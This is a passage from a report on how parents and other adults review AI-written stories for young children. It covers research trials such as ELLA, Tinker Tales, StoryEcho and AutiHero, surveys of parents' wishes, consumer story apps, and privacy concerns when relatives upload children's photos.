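Having a parent read and approve every reply on a phone during the session wouldn't work well either, because the child would have to wait for each one. An early version of ELLA, the storytelling robot for children aged 4 to 6, took about 10 seconds to reply. Children talked over it or lost interest, so the developers shortened the delay.

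### Where ELLA's prepared script ends

Ten children had the robot at home for eight days. Their parents chose four words for each child to learn and suggested themes, such as ponies or Minecraft. The researchers then read every story and every prepared question. *ELLA* doesn't describe any step at which a parent could read or change a story before the child heard it, although the developers had built a screen for reviewing stories, which they could presumably offer to parents.

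One of 5-year-old Jason's words was "somersault", and the model had written a question asking him to show how he would do one. In their review, the researchers removed requests like this because a child might get hurt.

After each prepared question about the plot or the new word, a language model wrote the robot's replies live. An automatic check looked for unsafe content, and if it found any, the model had to try again. The researchers saw nothing unsafe or inappropriate in the logs, and no parent reported feeling uneasy about the robot's behaviour. But they don't report testing whether the check would stop a new request for a somersault, which contains no violent or rude language.

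The researchers reviewed 320 stories and 960 prepared questions, but the children listened to fewer than half of the stories. According to the logs, the robot also gave at least 682 follow-ups that no adult had read beforehand, in which it simplified a question, built on an answer or otherwise encouraged the child to talk.

Live replies can make a conversation more personal. When the robot asked 6-year-old Isabella about an adventure she would like, she said she wanted to ride a roller coaster at Disney World. The robot then asked which part would be most exciting, a follow-up that a script written in advance could not have included. But live replies can also miss what a child is asking for. Sarah, who was 4, asked the robot to wait while she fetched her toy axolotl. It answered, "What a bright pink idea!" and asked her what had happened in the story.

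### A fixed plan with open words

*Tinker Tales* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a story live. A child puts toy characters and tokens on a board, scans them with a phone and talks to an AI storyteller. Ten children aged 6 to 8 tried it at home in sessions of about half an hour.

Every session has the same eight phases. After an opening chat, the child picks three characters, then builds the story's start, journey, climax and end. The session finishes with an activity about the story and a goodbye. At each of the four story stages, the child chooses a place, an object and an emotion. The model writes a short draft and two questions about it, then rewrites the draft once using the child's answers.

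An adult could review this plan in advance, along with the tokens. A parent whose child is afraid of the dark could leave the cave token in the box. But no adult could read every possible story. With seven places, seven objects and seven emotions, each stage has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. Four stages allow more than 13 billion sequences if the child can reuse tokens, not counting the choice of characters or anything the child says.

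What the child says can matter more than the tokens. One child asked for a story about a big monster and wanted it to end when "somebody kicks the monster and the monster dies." In the resulting story, the characters fought and defeated the monster. Many parents would be happy with that, but a parent who had approved all the tokens would have had no warning of it.

The fixed phases also do little to filter children's ideas. When children added something during the four story stages, the model used all of their main changes in 90% of cases and some of them in the other 10%. That is good for a child who wants to be the author, but it means the plan can't guarantee a gentle story. The model's instructions require it to be child-safe and follow the script closely, but they also allow relevant questions and chat outside the script.

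Parents can read transcripts and AI-written summaries of past sessions in a separate part of the app, but by then the child has already heard the story. An average session has about 53 turns. If the child and the AI take equal numbers of turns, the transcript is roughly 1,250 words long and takes about six minutes to read at 200 words a minute, which is much quicker than sitting through the session.

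The summaries are shorter than the transcripts, but they highlight storytelling skills and social and emotional engagement. A parent who wants to know whether anything frightening happened would probably need the transcript, which may itself be inaccurate because it depends on speech recognition. In one session, the model put "soda" into the story and the child objected, "I didn't say soda." Choi and colleagues don't report how often parents read the transcripts or whether they found problems.

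### StoryEcho's ending after the meal

The four-page ending that StoryEcho writes after the meal may not require the parent's approval. *StoryEcho* describes no second confirmation for it, but says more generally that parents review the generated story after the automatic check, and that review could include the ending. The session questionnaire had no separate question about the ending, so it doesn't resolve this.

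The gap matters because children read the new ending in 90 of the 91 sessions. It would also be easy to close. The ending doesn't have to appear within seconds, as a reply in a conversation does, and one parent washed the dishes while it generated. If its pages are as short as those in the main story, a parent could read all four in little more than a minute.

The parent could check whether the ending fits what the child did. The software bases the ending on a score for how far the child got with the food and a description of what happened, and some parents mentioned recording errors. A child who only touched the eggplant might feel pressured by an ending in which the hero happily eats a plateful. The parent was usually at the table, so they could spot this mistake better than an automatic check could.

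### What parents ask for

Parents who imagine a child talking freely with an AI tend to want both limits and information. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten US parents, nine of whom had a graduate or professional degree. Each had at least one child aged 4 to 15. The researchers described an AI chatbot for pretend play and showed two storyboards, but the parents didn't try a working system.

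The parents generally preferred the AI to stay within the chosen storyline, though one thought a more natural conversation might suit some children and purposes. One father wanted to be certain that a friendly dragon "can't turn into anything worse than that." Oh and colleagues conclude that parents should be able to adjust how much freedom the child has, and that the software should steer the child back to the story when necessary.

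One parent also asked for an alert if the child strayed from the planned play or showed unusually strong feelings, negative or positive. Others wanted to monitor conversations or receive regular summaries. One said a parent should either be there in person or have strong controls over what the child can access.

A parent can't listen to every reply while cooking dinner in another room, but freeing parents to do other things is one of the reasons for using such a tool. Seven of the ten parents thought AI could ease the burden of caring for or playing with their children, and four of them imagined it keeping a child busy while they did something else.

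Parents in a larger study also preferred alerts to constant supervision. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 24 parents judged up to 12 simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Their children were aged 6 to 18, but only four parents had a child aged 6 to 8, so the findings apply more to older children.

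| What parents wanted | Parents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| An alert about concerning activity | 20 |
| A full transcript afterwards | 13 |
| A summary afterwards | 8 |
| To be present whenever the child used the chatbot | 1 |

Parents could give more than one answer. Those with younger children were more likely to want full transcripts, which makes sense because a 6-year-old may not be able to explain what the chatbot said.

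In one exchange, a child asked a chatbot for a realistic story in which the child hurts someone. The chatbot wrote about emotional harm and guilt, without graphic violence. One parent thought it should not have written any story. Another thought the story might suit a teenager but not a 9-year-old. A single setting for "violence" wouldn't satisfy both parents, since one objected to the request and the other thought the child was too young for the story.

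Parents often wanted the chatbot to do more than refuse. Fourteen wanted it to find out what the child meant, and ten wanted it to send the child to a parent or other family member in some situations. Likewise, if a child wants to kill the monster in a story, a storytelling program could first ask what the monster did.

However, each exchange had just one message and one reply, and Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that some risks appear only over several turns. In a story, an idea that seems harmless at the start may become frightening by the climax.

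### What each substitute can prevent

Some substitutes for pre-use review can stop an unsuitable reply before the child hears it, while others only tell the parent about it.

| Substitute | Can it keep an unsuitable reply from the child? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from a list an adult has approved | Yes, if the adult catches the problem | Less personal conversation |
| Automatic check before the software speaks | Yes, if it recognises the problem | Misses harmless-sounding risks |
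| Rule to stay within the storyline | Sometimes | The storyline itself can become frightening |
| Adult in the room | Usually not the first one, but the adult can stop the session | Needs the adult's time and attention |
| Alert to a parent elsewhere | No, but the parent may stop what follows | False alarms and delay |
| Transcript or summary | No | Arrives after the session |

An approved list comes closest to ordinary review. ELLA picks its facial expressions and gestures from a fixed set, so an adult could check all of them in advance. Developers could do something similar with words if the software sorted each of the child's answers as correct, incorrect, off-topic or missing, and had one approved reply for each. Two follow-ups after a question would need 4 + 16 = 20 replies, or 40 for the two questions that have follow-ups. At 25 words each, an adult could read them in five minutes,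 almost as long as an average ELLA session. Isabella's robot would no longer mention her roller coaster, but it could still ask her to say more about her adventure.

This loss seems acceptable for vocabulary questions, where much of what a child might say is predictable. It would be harder to accept in Tinker Tales, where the children's own ideas are the point of the activity. An automatic check before each reply would probably be more practical there, along with a rule to soften frightening ideas instead of adding them to the story unchanged.

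Alerts are more useful for what the child says than for what the AI says. If the software can recognise an unsuitable reply quickly enough to warn a parent, it can usually withhold the reply instead. It can't control what the child says, and an adult may need to respond. This fits the findings of Driscoll and colleagues, in which parents most often asked for an alert about a child's concerning messages.

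Parents would also learn to ignore alerts if they got too many. If software checked all 53 turns of an average Tinker Tales session and wrongly flagged 1% of them, a parent would get at least one false alarm in about 41% of sessions, assuming the errors were independent. The actual false-alarm rate could easily be higher because children's stories are full of monsters, fights and lost parents.

An adult in the room can respond to things an alert would miss, such as a worried look. But families may not keep having an adult there. A parent or sibling was present for most ELLA sessions, though many families said the child used the robot more independently over time.

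### A goodbye at the wrong moment

One well-documented failure in the ELLA trial involved a speech-recognition error rather than unsafe language. Andrew, aged 4, asked the robot for another story one day but didn't get one because of the error. On the last day, he got only a goodbye story. He told the researchers that he didn't like the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me."

The problem was that the robot said a polite goodbye to a child who had just asked for more. Neither reading the script in advance nor running an automatic check for unsafe content would have prevented this, because the line itself was suitable.

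An adult in the room could have helped. When the same kind of error made the robot say goodbye to 6-year-old Helen, she turned to her parent, who said the robot must be really tired and helped her carry on. That was kind and quick, but it didn't tell Helen what had gone wrong. *ELLA* suggests that the robot itself should explain such problems simply, for example by saying it can't hear well because of the noise.

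A transcript might have helped Andrew's parents explain the mistake later, since the researchers could see from the logs what had happened. But a narrower set of replies could have prevented it. Before shutting down, the robot could always ask, "Do you want another story, or shall we stop?" and offer two large buttons for the answer. An adult could approve that question once, and a child in a noisy living room could answer it without speech recognition.

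## Does adult review help children learn?

Adult review may help children learn, but the main trials of parent-reviewed story tools can't show whether it does, because none of them gave reviewed stories to some children and unreviewed stories to others. The trials do show how parents adapt AI-written material, what parents think they gain from the work, and what drawbacks it can have for the child.

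Suppose a mother asks for a story to prepare her 4-year-old son for swimming lessons. She could help him learn in four ways:

- She fits the story to him, by changing "instructor" to "teacher" and moving the lesson to the pool he knows.
- She sets a goal, such as waiting on the side until the teacher calls his name.
- She prepares a question to ask him when the boy in the story reaches the water.
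- She thinks about his behaviour as she edits, realises that he runs off because he hates water in his eyes, and buys him goggles.

Only some of this depends on reviewing a draft. The parent can set the goal before the software writes anything, and the goggles will help even if the child never hears the story. So if children do well with a tool that involves their parents, the review step may not be the reason.

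### Fitting the material to the child

In *SET-PAiREd*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how parents adapt AI-written teaching material. They visited 20 US families, each with a child aged 3 to 5, for two and a half hours. The stories came from existing picture books. For each page, GPT-4o wrote a multiple-choice question about maths or literacy, an explanation of the answer, and an encouraging remark or fun fact. Parents could edit any of this by hand, regenerate it, or pick a different concept from a list. They then read two books with their child and a small robot, which could take over the reading, the quiz or both.

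Eleven of the 20 parents wanted questions that would challenge their child, and seven watched for questions that were too advanced. Eight generally avoided very easy questions but used some at the start or after a hard one to build confidence. One parent noticed that a question relied on uppercase and lowercase letters, which her daughter didn't know yet. Another objected to a question about front and back legs because the picture showed a front view.

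These corrections are sensible, and the model couldn't have made the one about letters without knowing the child. But parents didn't fully know their children's abilities either. They rated their child's maths and literacy before and after the reading session, and their ratings rose for the two most advanced levels of maths and for awareness of the sounds in words. Ho and colleagues conclude that parents tend to underestimate their children on harder material. If so, a parent who simplifies a question may make it easier than the child needs.

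The ratings are weak evidence of what the children knew. Each question had four possible answers, so a child who guessed would get about a quarter of them right, and a proud parent might count a lucky guess as knowledge. The researchers didn't test the children directly, so the study can't show whether they learned anything from either the edited or the unedited questions.

Some of the software's benefit may have gone to the parents. Fourteen parents said they struggled with teaching skills such as explaining a concept or thinking of a question. Eight liked getting ideas they might not have had themselves, and one said the questions let her daughter "show me things she knows that I otherwise wouldn't have asked". A parent who rewrote every unfamiliar question would lose this advantage. It might be better to keep one question that looks slightly too hard and see how the child responds, at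 least when the parent is there to help.

### Choosing what the story should teach

In *Colin*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a storytelling program in which the parent sets the lesson. The parent supplies an existing story and chooses the characters and theme, and GPT-4 turns these into a short four-part outline. The parent can regenerate the outline and any of the pictures. During the session, the model expands each part into up to 250 words, asks the child what should happen next, and works the answer into the story. Because the parent previews only a few sentences, the child may hear close to 1,000 words that no adult has read.

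An outline is still enough to check whether the plot teaches the intended lesson. Colin's instructions to the model include a sample story about a turtle who finds his shell a nuisance and throws it in the river. A bear plays it like a flute, a bird rides it like a skateboard, and the turtle is proud to have made his friends happy. One of the stated lessons is that children should cherish their own characteristics, but the turtle never takes his shell back. A parent could spot this in half a minute and ask for an ending where he takes it back.

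The trial involved 20 children aged 5 to 13, with an average age of 8, who each used Colin in a single one-hour session. They answered questions about the story before and after using the program, and three college students scored the answers. Scores for understanding the story's key ideas and the characters' feelings each rose by about two standard deviations. Knowledge of basic facts, such as what the animals were, didn't change significantly, probably because the children already knew most of them. At the end, eight children made up a new story with the same message and nine retold the original in their own words. The other three, aged 5 or 6, could do neither.

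These gains are nearly five times the average effect of interactive reading that Xing and colleagues found. Their size is more likely to reflect the test than the program. A child can't easily explain a turtle's feelings before hearing about the turtle, so almost any telling of the story would have raised the scores. There was no comparison group to show by how much.

The trial provides even less evidence about the preview. Every child used the version with a parent's theme, and Ye and colleagues don't report how many parents regenerated an outline or a picture. The children might have done just as well if the software had picked the theme.

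In a smaller test in the same paper, three student assistants compared questions written by GPT-4 with questions written by people and found the human ones less relevant to the story. People had often asked about daily life or their educational goals, and many of their questions needed only a yes or no. The yes-or-no questions are a weakness. But connecting a story to the child's own life is part of dialogic reading, so a question about last week's trip to the river can be worth keeping even if it isn't about the turtle in the story.

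### Thinking about the child's behaviour

In a final survey after two weeks of using AutiHero, parents rated each behaviour they had made a story about. They saw a positive change in the child for 76% of the behaviours, and said their own responses had become more positive for 82%. One child overcame a fear of rain, and another got along better with a younger sibling.

In interviews, parents described how this had happened. One told Lee and colleagues that creating a story was a chance to reflect on the child's behaviour and "think more from their perspective". Another said she would normally have nagged, but the story let her and her child talk about right and wrong instead. A third, who had come to accept certain behaviours as part of autism, began to think they could change.

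This is the best support for the idea that working on a story changes the parent, but it comes from 16 families with no comparison group. The parents chose the goals, made the stories and read them aloud before judging the results, so they had reasons to see progress. A similar doubt applies to the teachers' reports of progress in the large school trial of Social Stories.

Even if the children did improve, editing may have contributed little. The parents revised the text of only about a quarter of the stories, and they could have reflected while deciding what to ask for. They also taught while reading. Seven parents noticed that their child always chose the same kind of path, usually the good one, and most of them encouraged the child to try the other and see what happened. A calmer parent could also improve a child's behaviour, regardless of the story.

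The researchers could learn a little more from their existing data by comparing behaviours whose stories parents edited with those whose stories parents left unchanged. The comparison would be rough, because parents may have taken more trouble over the behaviours that worried them most.

### StoryEcho's effect on eating

The StoryEcho trial had a comparison group and a large effect, but it did not test adult review. Each of the 26 families had seven meals with a food the child disliked. After each meal, the parent recorded how far the child got on a scale from 1 (refusing to have the food nearby) to 10 (eating it almost normally). The average was 7.5 with the full system, roughly equivalent to swallowing a bite or two, and 4.8 with the simpler one, roughly equivalent to touching the food or bringing it to the lips.

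| Average parent rating | Full StoryEcho | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest step with the food (1–10) | 7.46 | 4.76 |
| Amount swallowed (0–5) | 2.65 | 1.43 |
| Resistance (1–7) | 2.59 | 3.98 |
| Pressure on and from the parent (1–7) | 3.09 | 4.69 |

On the scale for the amount swallowed, 1 means one small bite and 3 means four or five bites. The researchers adjusted for how the children had felt about the foods beforehand because, by chance, children in the full group had started out liking them more. After this adjustment, all four differences were statistically significant.

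Both versions used the same AI models to write picture books about the disliked food, and children could choose from the same story frameworks. The full version also linked the story to the meal. The child's character explored the food, and the child then tried similar steps with the real food. After the meal, the character's expression and the story's ending changed to reflect what the child had done. One child who had long been afraid of eggplant followed a suggestion in the story to touch it, which the mother called "a big step".

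The difference can't be attributed to review. If parents in both groups checked their books, checking doesn't explain why the groups differed. If only parents with the full system did, the effect of checking can't be separated from the effects of the character, the activities, the feedback and the new endings. *StoryEcho* reports that when asked which parts had helped, all 13 parents with the full system mentioned the character's feedback. The parts that the researchers counted didn't include review.

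The parents' ratings may also exaggerate the effect of the loop. Parents with the full system had to record small steps, such as sniffing a tomato, and then watched the software celebrate them. They may have noticed and remembered such steps better than parents who had only read a story. An observer who didn't know which version a family had used could check this by scoring videos of the meals.

### No reviewed-versus-unreviewed comparison

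The table shows what each trial compared. In every case, something other than review could explain the result.

| Trial | Children | The adult's part | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 20, aged 3–5 | Edited questions about existing books | Before and after one session | Parents' ratings of the child's ability |
| Ye and colleagues | 20, aged 5–13 | Chose the theme; could preview the outline and pictures | Before and after one session | Understanding and retelling the story |
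| Lee and colleagues | 16, aged 7–12 | Requested, edited and read stories | None | Parents' reports of behaviour after two weeks |
| *StoryEcho* | 26, aged 3–6 | Reviewed books and recorded meals in the full version | Similar books without the loop | Parents' reports of eating |

Review may still help, since parents' corrections to the robot's questions would probably make a quiz clearer for a 4-year-old. But better material doesn't always mean more learning, particularly when a parent reading aloud would have explained the confusing part anyway. The case for editing is probably strongest for material that a child will use alone, since nobody will be there to explain it.

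### What review costs the child

Parents could spend the time they use for editing with their child instead. One mother in the robot study had little interest in preparing questions and said, "I would rather spend that time playing an imaginative game with her." She may well be right, since dozens of experiments support reading and talking with a child, while the evidence for editing drafts is mostly parents' opinions. For a parent with 15 minutes before bed, a quick safety check and a long conversation about the story are probably better than careful rewriting.

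Waiting for a new story can also disrupt the timing. Families using StoryEcho usually read the book 5 to 30 minutes before the meal. If a parent rejected a story and the new one wasn't ready by dinner, the child would miss that day's preparation. Still, parents found the full version less of a burden than the simpler one, even though it took more work. Their children enjoyed it more, which may be why.

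Parents who are short of time may reuse stories they have already checked. Three parents in the robot study said they would do this, and six said they might use new material without reviewing it. Hearing a story again needn't bore a young child. One 5- or 6-year-old in the Colin trial liked the program because a busy father told a story only once, "but AI can tell me many times". The fixed plot that some AutiHero parents found repetitive is a bigger drawback than repeating a story.

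The adult's goal can also crowd out the child's ideas, which is a more serious drawback. Colin's instructions tell the model to fit the child's answers into the story if it can, but also to convey an educational message whatever the child says. If the child strongly resists, the model should persuade patiently and ask the question again. A child who thinks the turtle is better off without his shell, because he can run faster, has had an interesting idea. The program is supposed to use it and then steer the story back to the parent's lesson.

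A story's goal may be wrong for the child. Eighteen of the 218 AutiHero stories were about stimming, the repetitive movements, such as wiggling the fingers, that many autistic people make, and most of those stories encouraged the child to control it. Lee and colleagues warn that controlling or punitive stories about such behaviour could cause emotional stress. A parent might count less finger-wiggling as a positive change even if the child found it exhausting to hold back. Half of the parents also used the tool to give children more of a say, by making stories that encouraged the child to put needs and feelings into words.

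Parents and kindergarten teachers interviewed before the StoryEcho trial said that adults at meals often reminded a child or tried to persuade them before the child could respond, and the child then resisted. One teacher found that children who refused the chef's vegetables would eat ones they had helped to prepare. StoryEcho's designers therefore left some choices to the child.

### Whom AI prompts help and whom they limit

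An experiment with older children suggests that the same help can support one child and hinder another. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, asked 40 children aged 7 to 12 at a Chinese primary school to make up two stories each, one with a paper storyboard and one with StoryPrompt, a program that suggests ideas. For each of six paragraphs, StoryPrompt offered eight keywords, four closely related to the story so far and four that were more surprising. The children composed all the sentences themselves, building each paragraph around a keyword, and the program illustrated each paragraph.

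Five experts scored the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which method the child had used. Of the 38 children who finished both a paper story and an AI-assisted one, 27 did better with the AI and 11 did worse. Children whose paper stories ranked in the bottom third gained 0.81 points on average with the AI, mostly in creativity and detail. Those in the top third lost 0.29 points, mostly because their AI-assisted stories were less coherent and well structured.

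The weaker storytellers had different problems. One boy, whose paper story scored 1.35, seemed short of ideas. He accepted every keyword he was offered, made up the story as he went, and scored 3.00. A girl in fifth grade had put her effort into elaborate drawings and told a story of only 81 Chinese characters. When the program drew the pictures, her story was 476 characters long.

The strongest storyteller in the group instead saw her score fall from 4.65 to 3.30. She wanted to use her own ideas and asked in frustration, "Can I type my own keywords?!" Another good storyteller had the program redraw his pictures 30 times, 22 of them for the last paragraph, and seemed to lose track of the story.

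Part of this pattern may be chance. Fan and colleagues ranked the children by their paper stories and then measured the change from those same scores. A child whose paper story happened to be unusually good would probably do worse the next time, with or without AI. The researchers also ranked the children with some experts' scores and measured the change with the others', and the pattern held. One generous expert therefore can't explain it, but children having a good day still could, because all the experts scored the same story. A second paper story from each child would have helped to show how much of the pattern was chance.

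No adult reviewed the keywords or pictures, so the experiment applies to adult review only by analogy. But a parent's edits, like the keywords and pictures, give the child someone else's ideas, so they could have similar effects. A suggestion may be welcome to a child who can't think what happens next but annoying to one who has a plan. Fan and colleagues recommend letting strong storytellers type their own keywords or skip the prompts and pictures. A parent or teacher who knows the child could choose those settings before the session, which would take less time than editing and leave the plot to the child.

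Correcting a harmless mistake can also take away a child's chance to rework a story they are making up. A third-grade boy invented a villain, but the program made the character look adorable. Many adults would have regenerated the picture because it didn't match the text. The boy liked it and changed the villain's role in the story to fit the picture.

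## Who should review, and who answers for what gets through?

Suppose a language model writes a story for a boy about a first visit to the dentist. His mother knows he gags when anything touches his tongue, so she rewrites the page with the mirror. A therapist might object to the line "brave children don't cry" because it tells him to hide his fear. A teacher may remember that a girl in the class had two teeth pulled last week. A children's librarian could point out that the story stops before the dentist has finished, and that the library has better books on the subject.

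| Reviewer | Knows best | May miss | Children served by one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | This child's fears, habits and surroundings | Errors in unfamiliar subjects | Usually one |
| Teacher | What children of this age can follow | What happens at home | A whole class, if they share the story |
| Librarian | Children's books and the ages they suit | The individual child | Possibly hundreds |
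| Therapist | How to choose a goal and explain it | Details of family life | One, or several if the story is reused |

None of the trials gave the same stories to all four, so the table is based on what these people do. The differences in time are easier to estimate. If a story takes five minutes to check, a parent spends all five on one child. A teacher who checks one story for a class of 25 spends 12 seconds per child, but would need over two hours to check a different story for each. If two librarians each spent an hour on a book that 500 children then borrowed, they would spend about 14 seconds per child.

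A fault the librarians missed would reach many more children than one a parent missed. But each child's risk depends on how good the reviewers are, and two librarians with an hour each should do better than a tired parent with five minutes. A personalised story has only one reader, however, so 500 families can't share one expert review.

### What parents say they would accept

Many parents want an expert to check the pictures. NC State's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children's Books* describes a study of 13 families, with a child aged 4 to 8 and at least one parent taking part from each. Each family read two of three stories, following their usual routine as closely as possible. The pictures included AI art, human art, and human art altered with AI. The children rated the stories and pictures, and the researchers interviewed the parents.

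Most parents were willing to accept AI illustrations if a person had written the text and educators, librarians or other experts had reviewed the images. Some objected to replacing human artists at all, or disliked the artificial look. Most were uncomfortable with AI writing the text, as it does in AutiHero, StoryEcho and most of the consumer apps, so even a careful check of the pictures would not make these products acceptable to them.

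*"They all look mad with each other"* found that parents worried most about errors that might encourage unsafe behaviour. The children were more sensitive than their parents to the emotions in the pictures, and more likely to notice when these didn't match the story. A parent could therefore ask, during the first reading, how the people on a page are feeling. This is a good way to find a friendly scene full of angry faces, but it would come too late to keep a child from seeing a terrifying picture.

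The researchers also put a small label under each image to show whether AI had made it. Most parents and children didn't notice or use the labels, and several found them distracting. Parents preferred a clear notice on the cover, so they could decide whether to buy the book. Since expert review mattered to them too, the cover could also name the person who checked the pictures.

Thirteen families are too few to show how common these views are. The study also examined what parents would accept, which does not show whether experts catch more faults than parents do.

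### When the reviewer causes the problem

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful story, as the AutiHero stories about stimming show. Many autistic people find these movements calming, but Lee and colleagues report that most of the 18 stories guided the child to regulate the movements because they disrupted social norms. Two parents made three more stories about behaviour that may come from intense interests, such as talking to friends about one topic for too long.

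The parents had asked for these stories themselves. A parent who requested a story about keeping still on the bus and got a clear, friendly one would have had no reason to reject it. Rereading it wouldn't help, because the problem is in the request.

How the story treats the behaviour matters. In one invented version, a girl stops wiggling her fingers because the other passengers are staring, and her mother is proud of her. In another, the bus is loud, her fingers wiggle, and her mother offers her headphones. Both stories prepare her for the bus, but the first also teaches her that wiggling her fingers is wrong. If she were biting her hand instead, a story that helped her find a safer alternative would be reasonable.

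Lee and colleagues warn that parents may choose topics out of personal values or momentary frustration, rather than what evidence suggests the child needs. They didn't measure whether any child found the stories stressful, so this harm is possible but hasn't been shown. They suggest the software could recommend topics suited to the child's development and show parents model stories that handle sensitive behaviour supportively. Both measures would help before the parent has a draft to approve.

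### Should professionals write the stories?

Enkhjargal and colleagues cite AutiHero when they argue that trained practitioners should be the primary authors of therapeutic stories. They write that parents' priorities may conflict with therapeutic goals when parents are in charge. Practitioners have formal training and have worked with many children, which helps them choose situations, describe behaviour and judge whether a story is working. AdaptED Stories therefore puts a teacher or therapist in control of each draft.

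The argument for parent review is that parents know the child best, and some of the evidence for it comes from professionals. Before building AutiHero, Lee and colleagues interviewed ten autism experts. One recalled a parent whose child always touched a particular signboard before crossing the street, so the signboard had to be in the picture. The expert could not have learned this from training. Parents in the trial also wrote about recent events, such as a child peeing in the bathwater, and upcoming ones, such as a wedding.

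Training doesn't guarantee that a reviewer has a good goal, either. Autistic people have criticised some behavioural therapists for trying to suppress stimming, so a therapist might have approved the bus story too. An autistic adult who remembers being told to keep still might judge it better than a parent or a therapist.

Neither trial compared stories by parents with stories by professionals. But each side's argument is strongest on a different part of the job, so it makes sense to divide the work. A therapist and parent could agree once on the goal and approach, and the parent could then check the details of each story. Families without a therapist could start from model stories that professionals and autistic adults had reviewed together.

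### What consumer apps let adults control

Families who use a story app get a mix of controls, only some of which involve reading the story. In July 2026 Meta was testing StoryKit, a free iPhone app, in a few countries. Hall's *Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates ‘personalized children’s stories’* says that the user creates or photographs a character, then chooses a setting and a lesson such as kindness or courage. The app produces the text, pictures, narration and music. Tech2's *Meta tests StoryKit AI app for personalised children's bedtime stories* says that, according to Meta's listing, users don't need to write any of the story.

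The format affects how much of a story the adult can check before the child hears it. StoryKit can present a story as an illustrated book, a printable PDF, a text for the parent to read aloud or an audiobook for the car or the bath. A parent reading aloud sees each sentence just before the child hears it and can change a word or skip a line, but a parent who plays the audiobook while driving hears everything at the same time as the child.

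Meta says StoryKit is for people aged 18 and over, and promises AI content filters and PIN protection. The App Store rates the app 4+, as PCWPlus' *A Meta AI már esti mesét is tud olvasni a gyerekednek* points out. Apple's ratings describe an app's content, not its intended user, so the rating doesn't strictly contradict Meta's age limit. But parents who limit a child's device to apps rated 4+ shouldn't expect that setting to block StoryKit. PCWPlus advises parents to check the stories before a child sees them, even with the filters.

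With Google's Gemini Storybook, the adult also decides whether to read the story before the child hears it. Komando (2026), in *This free tool turns your kid’s pencil drawing into a 10-page storybook*, describes how it turns a photo of a child's drawing into a ten-page illustrated book in about two minutes, then reads it aloud.

Smaller apps advertise other controls. According to the App Store listing for *Fairytaler*, adults can edit any story, from plot details to the main character. *StorySafari*, for ages 3 to 10, lets parents manage limits on story creation, according to its App Store listing. *My Story Kids' Storybook Maker* is partly a place for children to publish their own books, and according to its App Store listing, parents can set a PIN and switch off the community library, publishing and comments.

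| App | Control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| StoryKit | Choice of character, setting and lesson | Shapes the story before the model writes it |
| StoryKit, My Story | PIN | Restricts access |
| Fairytaler | Editing of plot and characters | Lets the adult change the story |
| StorySafari | Limits on story creation | Restricts how the child makes stories |
| My Story | Switches for the library, publishing and comments | Limits contact with other users |
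| Let's Story | Fixed lists of plots, settings, characters and themes | Restricts what the child can request |

Of these, only editing requires the adult to look at the story. A PIN can keep a 5-year-old out of an app, but the parent can enter it without reading the story. The lists in Let's Story limit what can go wrong, but the developers chose them, so a parent whose child is afraid of one of the story settings has to watch for it. These controls are useful, but a company that calls them all "parental controls" may suggest that somebody has checked the story.

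### Books made by grandparents

In 2026 some parents began to complain about AI storybooks they hadn't asked for. WIRED reported in July on grandparents and other relatives who had ordered books starring the family's children from services such as Imagitime, StoryWonderBook and Childbook.ai. A father in Los Angeles said his mother-in-law had given his children, aged 1 and 3, four of these books. Two were "exactly the same" except for which child appeared in the story.

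A father in the Midwest told WIRED that his children, aged 7 and 3, found their books long and wordy and asked for *Little Blue Truck* instead. WIRED was reporting on a complaint, so it quoted unhappy parents, and many other children may love these books. But the dullness he described matches what parents said about Let's Story.

The gift-giver is the first reviewer in these cases, and may be a poor one. A grandmother can tell whether the girl in the pictures looks like her granddaughter, but may not know that her granddaughter has started having nightmares about dogs. The parents review the book second, when it arrives, and rejecting a present is much harder than deleting a draft on a phone. The wife of the father in Los Angeles didn't want to raise the subject with her mother.

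By then, the relative may already have uploaded the child's photo. Képernyőidő's *Cuki ajándéknak tűnik, de a gyerek fotója is kell hozzá* (2026) warns that parents often find out only when the book comes in the post, which is too late to take back the photo, though they can still keep the book from the child. The same thing happens with single pictures. The News International's *Grandparents are turning kids' photos into AI art* (2026) mentions a mother whose relatives sent her AI images of her toddlers riding the Polar Express, with their faces slightly altered.

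Relatives may still disagree after a parent bans sharing photos with AI. One parent on Reddit had told her mother not to give AI any family photos or identifying information. The grandmother still used characters who resembled the family and had their first names, so that the child would "see her family reflected". The parent thought this broke her rule, though the grandmother evidently saw it as a loving gift.

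Parents can also register other people's children. In the AutiHero example, the father registers his daughter's friends Max and Mia as well as his own family, and the software can use photos of them. The scenario doesn't mention anyone asking Max's parents.

#### What happens to the photographs

Xu, who studies AI-generated children's literature at Macquarie University, writes in *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* (2026) that most of these platforms offer only limited transparency about privacy. Parents may not know whether a company shares the photos or could later use them to train AI. Imagitime told WIRED that it doesn't share user data with unauthorised third parties or use it for AI training, but a company can keep both promises and still store a child's photo for years. The other two companies didn't reply.

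The personalised "Me Books" of the 1970s and 1980s carried less risk. The publisher inserted details about the child into one of several stories that someone had already written in full, and it didn't need a picture of the child's face to make the book.

AutiHero shows that a tool can use photos without keeping them. Lee and colleagues deleted the originals after turning them into portraits, and they used an OpenAI business service that neither stores the input nor trains on it. They suggest future tools could extract a person's features on the family's device, so the original photo never leaves it.

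A simpler precaution is to describe the child in words, which StoryKit allows. "A girl with curly brown hair and red boots" is enough for most 4-year-olds to recognise themselves. If a relative wants to use a photo, the service could wait for a parent's permission before processing it. A relative could still pretend to be the parent, but most relatives in these disputes seem to have been enthusiastic rather than deceitful.

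### What the rules require

None of the main rules on AI and children requires a parent to read an AI-written story before a child does. Some cover the data a story app collects, and others apply only in schools.

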